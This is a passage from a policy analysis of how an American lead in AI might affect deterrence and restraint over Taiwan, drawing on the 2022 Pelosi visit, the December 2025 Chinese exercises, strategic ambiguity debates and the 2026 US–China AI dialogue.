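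Kavanagh goes further than any of them and wants Washington to rule out fighting directly for Taiwan. She expects Beijing to stay patient as long as its chances of unification do not seem to be disappearing, and thinks American withdrawal would make it more patient still. But she admits it is hard to say whether withdrawal would raise or lower the risk of war. Templeman expects that an American promise not to fight would sharply increase pressure on Taipei to negotiate a takeover.

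How likely Beijing is to fight while behind in AI depends heavily on its patience, which experts disagree about. Stares and Sacks see growing impatience, and Pottinger and Turpin quote Secretary of State Antony Blinken's 2022 statement that Beijing had decided to pursue unification on a "much faster timeline". Templeman doubts this, noting that Chinese military activity near Taiwan began increasing after Tsai Ing-wen took office in 2016, not when Xi came to power in 2012, which suggests that Beijing was reacting to events in Taiwan. If he is right, an AI lead alone is less likely to provoke an attack, but a bold move by Taipei is more likely to matter.

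### Nancy Pelosi's visit in 2022

The best-documented Chinese response to an unwelcome move followed House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's trip to Taipei. For *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, Scobell, Shao and colleagues (2025) interviewed more than a dozen American policymakers and analysts and about as many Chinese ones. Pelosi had planned to go in April 2022 but caught COVID-19, and the Americans thought the delay gave Beijing months to prepare a larger response.

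Each government had trouble judging the other's intentions. Biden said on July 20 that the US military thought the trip was a bad idea, and he spoke to Xi by phone on July 28. Some of the Chinese interviewees believed the call would not have happened unless the two sides had agreed that Pelosi would stay away. On July 29 Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote online that China's military had the right to "forcibly dispel" her plane. American officials could not be sure whether he spoke for Beijing, so they prepared for an emergency.

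According to Ding in *Buckle Up*, Pelosi landed in Taiwan on August 2, the first sitting Speaker to visit in 25 years. She met President Tsai and the chairman of TSMC, and left the next day. Her pilots flew a route away from Chinese forces, and the American interviewees said Beijing sent no aircraft near hers until she had taken off from Taiwan.

Beijing took its largest measures after Pelosi had left. Its forces declared six exclusion zones around the island and, for the first time, formally held exercises off the east coast, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Four Years Later* (2026). They also fired ballistic missiles, some of which landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, apparently by mistake. *An Overview of Chinese Military Activity Near Taiwan in Early August 2022* (Dotson, 2022) dates the most intense phase to August 3–10. Beijing canceled three sets of military talks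 with Washington and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drug control.

The visit did not lead to fighting, and both groups of interviewees described efforts to keep the situation under control. Washington postponed a long-range missile test to calm things down, although the Chinese interviewees did not recognize the delay as a message until much later. The episode is good evidence that Beijing can severely punish a symbolic act without going to war. Such options make war less likely because Beijing does not have to choose between fighting and doing nothing.

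Beijing also seems to have gained from its response. The Chinese interviewees believed the exercises had deterred the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, from going to Taiwan. He met Tsai in California in April 2023 instead. The Americans said the exercises had established a "new normal", in which Chinese forces operate closer to the island and to its east. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, the visit gave Beijing a convenient pretext to reject the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the strait.

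Hu's post was a small test of the argument about legitimacy. It led some Chinese citizens to expect that their air force would stop Pelosi, and the government disappointed them without visible harm to itself. Some of the American interviewees thought Beijing kept Hu quiet a year later, when Lai Ching-te, then vice president, stopped in New York. Chinese leaders evidently care about public expectations but can manage them, at least when the issue is a visit, though a declaration of independence would be much harder to play down.

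When Speaker Newt Gingrich went to Taiwan in April 1997, a year after the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups in response to Chinese missile tests, Beijing did little more than complain. In 2022, when China was far stronger, Beijing responded to the same kind of visit with exercises that, according to CSIS's *Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis*, far exceeded those of 1995–96. The contrast supports Pottinger and Turpin's claim that weakness restrains Beijing. But relations were improving in 1997, and Gingrich had stopped in Beijing first, so military strength was not the only difference.

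### The exercises of December 2025

From December 29 to 31, 2025, China held another exercise around Taiwan, Justice Mission 2025. It began eleven days after Washington announced the $11 billion arms package. Reed, Connell and Walberg, in *Creeping Closer*, call it the fifth and most significant round since Pelosi's visit. Meng and Xu-Pan (2025), in *PLA drills*, a commentary in the state-run *China Daily*, count it as the seventh. They say the arms sale prompted it and that Beijing meets every such move with "tighter pressure".

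Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser quoted by Focus Taiwan, thinks Chinese officials would have held the drills anyway and presented them as retaliation for the sale. The timing does not show whether the sale prompted the drills, because Beijing objects to so many things. If it disliked 25 American or Taiwanese acts a year and they happened at random, about 62 percent of all two-week periods would contain at least one. Beijing could then blame most of its exercises on a recent act, whatever their real purpose.

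The content of the drills suggests that preparation was a large part of their purpose, beyond expressing anger about an arms sale. Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, found that the exercise resembled earlier ones in scale and location but included more rehearsal for an invasion. He connects it with Xi's order that the military be able to act against Taiwan by 2027. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025) describes how, in the days before the exercise, coast guard ships practiced boarding and seizing vessels, which would be useful in a blockade.

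The exercises also show restraint, since Beijing chose to rehearse rather than attack after the largest arms package ever. But they slowly escalated the dispute, because each round made the presence of Chinese forces near the island seem more normal. Stares and Sacks quote Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, warning that an exercise could soon hide the signs of a real attack. If Washington or Taipei made a bold move while Chinese forces were already at sea, Beijing could quickly turn an exercise into a war.

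No government in Taipei has declared independence, so none of these cases shows how Beijing would respond if one did. The record since 2022 also does not show how China would behave if it were far behind, because its forces were stronger in those years than ever before. The missile tests of 1995–96, which followed President Lee Teng-hui's visit to the United States, are a better guide to how a weaker China might behave. Beijing risked a confrontation over a symbolic act but did not attack, and it ended its exercises after the American carriers arrived.

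### What Beijing says about American support

Chinese officials have long made their own version of the moral hazard argument. They accuse Taipei of "relying on the United States to seek independence", and Washington of using the island against China. According to the Chinese account, Xi made both charges to Biden in a November 2021 video call and compared such behavior to playing with fire. In August 2022, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated that Washington wanted to "use Taiwan to contain China", Glaser and colleagues report.

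Wang also rejected the explanation that Biden could not stop Pelosi because Congress is independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China Punishes Taiwan for Pelosi's Visit* quotes him saying that the United States must meet its international obligations regardless. If Beijing holds the president responsible for whatever Congress does, emboldened legislators could provoke it even if the president is cautious.

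Global Taiwan Institute (2026) reports that in December 2025 the military command that ran the exercise called it a "stern warning" to separatists and interfering foreign forces. China's foreign ministry blamed both Lai's conduct and the American arms. Some Chinese interviewees in Scobell and Shao's study said that if cooperation between Washington and Taipei became normal, Chinese military action would too.

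These statements are evidence of what Beijing wants others to believe. Beijing gains by exaggerating its resolve, so they cannot establish that it would fight over the next arms package. But they do show that Beijing already attributes Taiwanese boldness to American support, so it would probably blame Washington for a bold move by Taipei, even one Washington had opposed.

Beijing's complaints during the exercises were about visits, weapons and separatism, not AI. Chinese military planners do worry about falling behind in technology. China's 2019 defense white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" and warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap. But it treated this as a general problem for the armed forces and did not describe American AI as a threat to unification. If Chinese leaders still treat AI and Taiwan as separate subjects, fear of the US lead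 is less likely to make them attack, but the lead is also less likely to deter them. A president who counted on it to make Beijing back down could be badly mistaken.

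## How Washington can restrain Taipei and itself

Washington can restrain Taipei from taking risks by leaving its help uncertain, attaching conditions to it, controlling the supply of weapons or warning Taipei against a particular step. It can also give Beijing assurances, so that a bold step by Taipei is less likely to start a war. This assumes that Washington is the more cautious partner. If an AI lead made Washington the bolder one, Congress, allies or the fear of nuclear war would have to restrain it.

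### How much doubt is enough

Strategic ambiguity affects both Beijing and Taipei through the same estimate, how likely the United States is to fight. Benson treats this policy as a single public promise to intervene with some probability. A patron state usually makes its intervention uncertain by leaving the decision to a body whose verdict nobody can predict, though in principle it could tie the decision to a random event.

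Suppose Beijing gains 40 from attacking Taiwan if the Americans stay out and loses 60 if they fight. It attacks if it puts the chance of American intervention below 40 percent. The step toward statehood from the earlier example is worth 10 to Taipei and carries a 15 percent chance of a Chinese attack. Taiwan loses 40 in a war with American help and 100 in a war without it, so Taipei takes the step if it puts the chance of help above about 56 percent. Any shared estimate between 40 and 56 percent restrains both governments.

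Suppose an AI lead raises Beijing's loss in a war with the United States from 60 to 100, and cuts Taiwan's loss in a war that the Americans join from 40 to 20. The range that restrains both governments falls to between 29 and 42 percent. An estimate of 50 percent, which used to restrain both governments, now emboldens Taipei. The lead would probably also raise the estimate, because the United States is more likely to join a war in which it would lose less.

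Washington could respond by sounding less committed to defending Taiwan, since Beijing would need less deterring. But few presidents would want to sound less willing to fight just as their forces became stronger, and nobody knows to within ten percentage points how likely US intervention must seem to deter Beijing without emboldening Taipei.

Benson also expects powerful patrons to be especially careful, because their clients gain the most from being rescued. Promising only limited help would not solve the problem. Once in a war, the United States would want to win, so neither Taipei nor Beijing would expect it to keep to that limit.

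The evidence that ambiguity works is mostly that Beijing has not invaded and Taipei has not declared independence. Benson acknowledges that the peace might have had nothing to do with American policy.

### When nobody knows the odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins, as if the unknown mix always made them more likely to lose.

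*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a game theory paper, applies this idea to Taiwan. In its model, a great power decides whether to protect a smaller state from a rival great power. Neutrality invites an attack, while a firm promise creates moral hazard, since the smaller state may, for example, spend less on its own defense. Leaving the odds of intervention unknown deters best, because the uncertainty leads China to act as if the United States would fight while Taiwan behaves as if it can't count on US help.

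In the earlier example without a lead, suppose Beijing and Taipei know only that the chance of American intervention is between 20 and 80 percent. Beijing plans for 80 percent and Taipei for 20, so both are deterred by a wider margin than if they knew the chance was 50 percent.

Glenn Snyder had recommended the same pair of opposite beliefs in 1984. A patron could try to create them by telling each side something different, as Eisenhower did in 1954. Washington told the Nationalists in secret notes that it would decide for itself whether to help them, while Eisenhower and Dulles talked openly about using nuclear weapons against China. Benson doubts that such a policy can last, because both audiences can see the patron's dilemma. The Ellsberg version avoids this problem because Washington deceives neither side, and both read the same message pessimistically.

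The result depends most on both governments being pessimistic. If both are optimistic, ambiguity becomes the worst policy. Beijing attacks because it plans for only a 20 percent chance of American intervention, or Taipei takes its step because it plans for an 80 percent chance. Overconfidence therefore makes leaders bolder and also weakens the main American tool for restraint.

Many Taiwanese voters seem to expect American help even if Taiwan's own actions prompt a Chinese attack. Yuan-kang Wang's *Taiwan Public Opinion on Cross-Strait Security Issues* (2013) reports four surveys between 2003 and 2011 that asked whether the United States would send troops if China attacked because Taiwan had declared independence. More people said yes than no in every survey, with 56 percent saying yes and 27 percent saying no in 2011. Taiwan's presidents have better information than voters and have mostly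 been more careful than these answers would suggest.

The paper also assumes that Washington can choose how much doubt to create, but an AI lead might take that choice away. If the lead convinced everyone that the chance of US intervention was between 60 and 95 percent, Taipei's worst case would be 60 percent, which is above the 56 percent it needs. Taipei would then take the step even if Washington's statements did not change.

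By contrast, an extension of the model implies that a large AI lead would help Washington stay ambiguous, because only a great power that is clearly stronger than its rival can do so. Once China is about as strong as the United States, it can offer Taiwan security guarantees too, and Washington has to firmly promise to defend Taiwan to keep it from switching sides. But Benson regards the United States as Taiwan's only possible defender, which makes a change of sides hard to imagine. The extension makes more sense if "switching sides" includes Taipei negotiating unification out of fear.

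Some reasons to doubt that Washington would help Taiwan, such as China's nuclear weapons and the president's temperament, have little to do with who has the best AI. An essay by Joshua Rovner in War on the Rocks argues that Washington's decision would depend on the circumstances of the crisis, whatever earlier presidents had said. American companies led in AI in 2026 when Trump called Taiwan's weapons a negotiating chip, so the lead did not make American help look certain.

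Doubt about whether Washington would intervene might disappear faster once a crisis had begun. The Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* describes a rival that tests a commitment because it looks limited, but whose attack makes it harder for the patron to stand aside. If AI had also made heavy losses look unlikely, a leader in Taipei could reasonably expect Washington to be drawn in.

### The dispute over clarity

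In September 2020 Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington replace ambiguity with strategic clarity, an explicit promise to defend Taiwan. (This David Sacks is not the investor who later advised Trump on AI.) They argued that China had become strong enough to be tempted to attack, so doubt about the American response was now dangerous. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* quotes them as saying that deterring Taiwan from declaring independence "is no longer a primary concern".

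Later supporters have developed the argument. Mazza (2021), in *Shoot It Straight on Taiwan*, says the balance of risk has changed because Beijing is committed to unification, while Taiwan's voters are cautious enough to have rejected a 2018 proposal to compete at the Olympics as "Taiwan". Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan*, by a game theorist and former fighter pilot, calls for Washington to commit itself and rally other countries. Turpin (2026), in *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, argues that the policy dates from a time when the United States and China seemed to be growing closer. China now has the world's largest navy and about 28 percent of global manufacturing, against 17 percent for the United States.

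The arguments for replacing strategic ambiguity mostly start from China's growing strength. If AI restored a clear US military advantage, Beijing would be less tempted to attack and Washington would have less need to promise to defend Taiwan. An AI lead could therefore weaken the main reason for replacing ambiguity, though it could also undermine ambiguity itself.

Defenders of ambiguity doubted that the United States could keep such a promise. The Diplomat's *'Strategic Clarity' Won't Solve the United States' Taiwan Dilemma* (2020) replied to Haass and Sacks that a commitment means little unless the country making it is certain to be able to carry it out. RUSI's *Why 'Strategic Ambiguity' Trumps 'Strategic Clarity' on Taiwan* mentions war games in which US forces suffer heavy losses. A real military lead would largely answer these objections. It would not address RUSI's other concern, that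 Beijing would take offense at a foreign guarantee over territory it considers its own.

Mazza finds one argument for ambiguity compelling, and it is similar to Templeman's. If Taiwan were sure of American help, it would have no reason to give in to pressure, so Beijing might conclude that only force could bring unification. Mazza replies that this argument assumes Beijing still believes in peaceful unification and would tolerate Taiwan's autonomy indefinitely. Taiwanese opinion polls give Xi reason to doubt that unification can be peaceful, and he has tied it to a national revival due by 2049.

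Mazza may be right about the deadline, but Beijing doesn't behave as if it has given up on diplomacy. Xi spent part of his 2026 summits trying to change a few words in the American position on independence, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had already settled on war.

The two sides also disagree about the survey evidence. Johnston and colleagues found that certainty of American help made independence more popular. Mazza objects that China had already used force in their scenario, so deterrence had failed. He also counts the result in favor of clarity, because an attack that pushed Taiwan toward independence would be a worse outcome for Beijing. His objection to that experiment is good, but Son and Lee later found a similar effect when China was only threatening Taiwan.

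Clarity works partly through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds that the ability to create larger audience costs can leave a defender worse off. It proposes that the defender instead commit in advance to a schedule of expensive signals while remaining free to decide whether to fight. Washington might decide beforehand how many ships it would send for each level of Chinese pressure, and write the schedule into law or an automated algorithm. In the model, this makes war less likely. But the model builds on earlier work by Fearon, which Benson points out omits moral hazard, so it offers little guidance on how Taipei would react. It also assumes that a president could not override the schedule.

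### Promises with conditions

A conditional promise is meant to provide the benefits of clarity without emboldening Taipei. In The Strategist's version, the United States would publicly guarantee help against an unprovoked attack, so Beijing would know that such an attack meant war with the United States. The guarantee would not cover an attack that Taipei had provoked, so Taipei would know that it would fight alone if it declared independence.

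It would be hard to decide who provoked whom. Beijing would blame Taipei for any war, and Taipei and Washington might disagree about what counts as a provocation.

Taipei also has to believe that Washington would stay out of a war Taiwan provoked, and an AI lead makes that harder to believe. In the earlier example, Washington valued saving Taiwan at 50 and its losses could be anything from 0 to 100, so the chance that it would help was 50 percent. Suppose it valued saving Taiwan at only 35 if Taiwan had provoked the war. The chance of help would then be 35 percent without a lead, but 56 percent with a lead that limited American losses to 62.5. That is higher than the 50 percent chance Taiwan had without the lead when it had not provoked the war. With the lead, a Taiwan that had not provoked the war would get help 80 percent of the time, so provoking one would still reduce its chances, but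 perhaps not by enough to restrain a determined president.

Taiwanese voters seem to distinguish between an unprovoked attack and one that follows a declaration of independence. In Yuan-kang Wang's 2011 figures, 74 percent expected American troops in the first case and 57 percent in the second. Washington had made no formal promise to send troops in either case, so voters may have learned the distinction from years of American statements.

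The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, a summary of a student debate at Harvard in February 2026, raises the possibility of firmly promising to defend Taiwan against invasion while staying ambiguous about blockades. It also suggests that any stronger promise should come with targets for Taiwan's defense spending and an expectation that Taipei will avoid provocative language. Spending targets would limit how far Taipei could neglect its own defense, and an AI lead would not make them harder to check. However, a blockade could starve the island without triggering the promise.

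### Allies as restrainers

According to Priebe and colleagues, states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts worldwide. This may be partly because cautious states are more willing to accept conditions. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that alliances among democracies were more likely than others to oblige members to consult in a future crisis rather than to fight. They attribute this to democratic leaders' fear of the consequences of breaking a promise.

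Consultation can restrain a client that values the alliance. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, model a crisis with a challenger, a target and the target's ally. The alliance affects both what the challenger demands and whether the target gives in. They conclude that allies can often steer both sides toward peace.

Suppose Beijing demands that Taipei cancel a referendum. Taipei would lose 12 points by canceling and an average of 8 by refusing, so it refuses. Washington then advises Taipei to cancel and says it will reduce its future support if Taipei ignores the advice. If the lost support is worth 3 points to Taipei, refusing means losing 11, and Taipei still refuses. If it is worth 10, refusing means losing 18, and Taipei cancels.

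A US lead in AI could make Taipei easier to restrain. If Taiwan's air defenses and drones depended on American models, data and software updates, American support would be worth much more to it than weapons it could stockpile. Washington could also restrict access to these within hours, whereas it can't take back a missile it has delivered.

Dependence has given Washington this kind of influence before. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer who had been spying for the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then pressed Taipei to shut down a reactor that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. Taipei complied largely because it needed American support. Ukraine is a more recent example. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence to Kyiv after Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarreled in public. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American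 proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington resumed both.

But if Washington switched off Taiwan's targeting data in a crisis to stop a reckless Taiwanese president, it would also give Beijing an excellent opportunity to attack. Taipei would know this and might doubt that Washington would do it. A threat to withhold support is more believable in peacetime, when Washington can delay an update or a new system without leaving the island open to attack.

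Taipei can also reduce its dependence by running open-weight models on its own computers, where no American company could switch them off. But the best of these models are Chinese, and Taiwan's military is unlikely to trust them. How much the AI-assisted command systems in Lai's proposed defense budget would restrain Taipei depends partly on who writes and maintains the software.

Taipei's dependence on Washington gives a president the control to restrain it, but one who preferred a confrontation could use that control to push Taipei into one.

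### Warnings to Taipei and assurances to Beijing

If Washington warns Taiwan's president privately, he can back down without embarrassment, but he can also ignore the warning without political consequences at home. Voters who hear a public warning learn that their president is endangering American support. A public warning also reassures Beijing, though Beijing can use it against Taipei. Bush's public rebuke of Chen Shui-bian in 2003 partly worked, since Chen softened his referendum but did not cancel it.

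Washington's clearest success in restraining Taipei came in 1962. Chiang Kai-shek wanted to exploit the famine on the mainland by invading, and Beijing moved troops to the coast opposite Taiwan. In June the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not support a Nationalist attack. A few days later President Kennedy said publicly that Washington opposed the use of force in the area. Chiang did not invade. He could hardly have crossed the strait without American ships, which made the warning easy to believe.

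Washington restrained Chiang Kai-shek and reassured Beijing in 1962, when the United States was far stronger than China, so superiority does not stop a president from doing either. It may even help, because a president in a strong position has less reason to worry about looking weak. But Chiang needed American help to attack the mainland, whereas a modern president of Taiwan needs none to announce a referendum. A warning that Taiwan would be on its own works only if its president believes it, and a US lead in AI would make it less believable.

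Assurances to Beijing become harder to believe as American power grows, as Glaser and colleagues argue. Washington can partly make up for this by taking steps that hurt it politically. When the Bush administration publicly opposed Chen's later referendum on joining the United Nations, it angered supporters of Taiwan in both countries, and Beijing could see that. Trump's return to wording that his own State Department had deleted suggests that a sentence on a website is easier to reverse.

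Washington and Beijing may not mean the same thing by their assurances. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the May summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington described a set of practical deals, while Beijing described a doctrine for the whole relationship. If Beijing thinks the doctrine rules out large arms sales to Taiwan and Washington does not, Beijing will see the next such sale as a broken promise.

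### What restrains Washington

Congress can restrain a president mainly by withholding support. Lawfare's *Taiwan, "Strategic Clarity" and the War Powers* argues that a president can order troops into combat almost at will but is unlikely to risk a major war without Congress's support, because the political exposure would be enormous. For the same reason, Beijing would have trouble believing a threat that Congress did not back.

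An AI lead would weaken this restraint if it reduced American casualties. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows without approval from Congress. Its lawyers argued that the operation did not count as "hostilities", partly because Americans faced little danger. A president with a fleet of uncrewed ships in the Taiwan Strait could make the same argument, although China, unlike Libya, could strike back at American bases.

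Congress is sometimes bolder than the president, as with the resolution to recognize Taiwan and the stalled arms package. In recent years, the president has restrained Congress on Taiwan about as often as the reverse.

Japan can restrain Washington more directly. Under a 1960 agreement, Washington must consult Tokyo before using bases in Japan for combat operations elsewhere. CSIS war games published in 2023 suggested that the United States could hardly defend Taiwan without those bases. This gives Tokyo something close to a veto, though a Japanese government may consent in advance, as the secret Cold War arrangement on the bases shows. Long-range drones that didn't need Japanese runways would weaken the veto.

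Tokyo might not use its influence to urge caution. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. Beijing told its tourists to stay away from Japan. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump then advised Takaichi not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan. Her government denied that he had. If the report is right, Washington was restraining Japan.

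Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest restraint. Suppose a war over Taiwan would do the United States 100 units of conventional harm and carry a 5 percent chance of a nuclear exchange that would do another 2,000. The total expected harm would be 200. An AI lead that cut the conventional harm by two fifths, to 60, would cut the total by only a fifth, to 160. The lead could also make nuclear use more likely, because China might use its nuclear weapons if it were losing quickly. If the chance rose from 5 to 8 percent, the expected harm would be 220, more than without the lead. A president who understood this would not become bolder, but one who believed that AI could disarm China would ignore the nuclear risk.

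### The dialogue on AI

The United States and China also began talking about AI itself in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed it in May, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September talks as the first of their kind under Trump. During Xi's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a name Trump prefers.

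Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

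The channel could help in an accident. If a software fault caused an American drone to fire on a Chinese ship, a quick and believable explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel would do much less to restrain a president who deliberately sends warships through a blockade because he expects Beijing to give way. The announced terms do not mention Taiwan or limits on military AI. Biden and Xi had gone a little further on military AI in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

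Disagreement about who is ahead is one way an AI lead might cause a war, and in principle the dialogue could also reduce it. The disagreement was still evident in July, when Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

Beijing tends to close such channels when it is angry. It canceled military talks after Pelosi's visit in 2022. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said Beijing refused the US defense secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. If Beijing suspended an AI channel at the start of a crisis over Taiwan, the channel would be unavailable in the weeks when an accident was most likely.
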